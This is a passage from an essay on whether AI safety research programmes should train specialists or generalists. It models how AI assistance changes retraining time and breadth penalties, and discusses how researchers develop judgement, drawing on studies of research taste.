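Either change alone would be enough to favor one kind of training, but together they nearly cancel out. Generalists come out slightly ahead because the penalty for breadth has fallen by two thirds and retraining time by a little less. If retraining took 0.4 years instead of 0.5, a field of generalists and a field of specialists would do equally well again.

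AI assistance also makes the choice between training generalists and specialists matter less. If neither retraining nor breadth reduced output, either field would produce 400 units on average. Without AI, both fall 60 units short of that, but with both improvements neither falls more than 25 short. A funder who picks the wrong kind of training therefore loses little, provided that AI helps this much with both.

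Faster research could change the balance between specialists and generalists again. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* cites a METR estimate that AI is speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. If AI only doubled everyone's output, both totals would double and the choice would stay the same. But agendas might also succeed or fail sooner. Suppose the field learns which agenda is right after one year instead of two, and has a year and a half left to use the answer instead of three. The break-even then falls from 1.2 years to 0.6, because a specialist who spends a year retraining misses two thirds of the remaining time instead of one third. AI would have to halve retraining time to keep specialists from becoming less competitive with generalists.

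That calculation keeps the penalty for breadth fixed at 15%, which may be too low for generalists. When many new results arrived in parts of mathematics after 1989, generalists there fell behind, probably in part because they had more to keep up with. AI summaries might prevent this in alignment, or AI may soon write so many papers that even a specialist struggles to follow one agenda.

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI reduces the time alignment researchers need to retrain, or the depth they lose by working across several agendas. For a specialist moving between interpretability and evaluations, retraining time seems likely to fall more than the loss of depth would for a generalist. Much of what the specialist has to learn is literature and code, and AI is good at explaining both. AI tools also seem most useful to people with engineering experience, which the specialist already has.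 A generalist gets the same help with reading but still has fewer hours for experiments in each agenda. If retraining time does fall more, AI strengthens the case for specialists who switch late, at least when they move between similar agendas.

The argument is weaker for a move from agent foundations to experiments on language models. An AI agent can write code for a mathematician who makes this move, but the mathematician may not be able to tell when the code is bad, just as the junior engineers in MATS's interviews could not. AI could make such a researcher look productive within weeks without making the results trustworthy.

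### Where does the remaining judgement come from?

If agents run most of the experiments, people will spend more time deciding what to measure and whether to believe the results. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects that researchers who hand measurable tasks to AI will have more time to work out how AI systems could cause harm, design new measures and interpret surprising results. People who design training programmes need to know whether researchers learn these skills by specialising, by working broadly or just by spending years in research.

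Depth seems most important for spotting mistakes. An interpretability specialist who has seen several promising methods fail knows which checks a new result ought to pass, and a generalist with a year's experience in interpretability may not. *IdeaTaste* also suggests that depth matters. The models it tested knew a field's tasks and methods, as a well-read generalist could, but failed to find the approaches that the field's researchers pursued.

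The discussions between researchers in *TASTE* show what this knowledge consists of. Baig, Joren and Benton traced 23% of disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Another 9% arose because one person didn't know about relevant earlier work. Someone who had worked in the agenda for years would know more about both. The researchers sometimes judged proposals outside their own areas, and *TASTE* recommends that future studies rely on people's narrower expertise. The recommendation is sensible but still needs testing, for example by checking whether specialists predict experimental results in their own agenda better than other researchers do.

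A further 21% of disagreements were about how to weigh a proposal's importance against its novelty and its chances of making progress. Deep knowledge of one agenda helps less here, and may bias people towards the problems they know. Comparing agendas requires some knowledge of each, though perhaps not enough to do research in all of them. Regular arguments with people who think differently may be an easier way to get that knowledge. Interviewees in the 2024 interviews said that connectors develop their ideas this way, and specialists can do the same in informal conversation.

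Experience alone does not seem to be enough for good judgement. The ten researchers in *TASTE* had up to four years of experience and still agreed little better than chance at first. A long career in one agenda might improve researchers' judgement or just make their opinions firmer, and measuring how much they agree would not distinguish the two. Engineering experience is a partial exception because people can use it to check AI-written code in any experimental agenda.

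AI may also make judgement harder to acquire. Iterators have traditionally developed research taste by running many experiments and discussing them with colleagues. If agents run the experiments, newcomers could miss the practice they need to become the senior researchers whom employers cannot find. Replacing junior staff with agents saves an employer money, but several years later it could leave the field with nobody to supervise junior staff or agents.

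Newcomers may instead learn faster. The agents in Anthropic's study wrote a short paper on each of their methods, and a newcomer could predict which methods would work and then check the results. Doing this for a hundred methods might take a few weeks, while running a hundred experiments by hand could take a year or more. A mentor could also choose the methods from several research agendas, which would give the newcomer some practice outside their own. But most of these exercises would come from problems that already have benchmarks, and people will most need judgement about problems without them.
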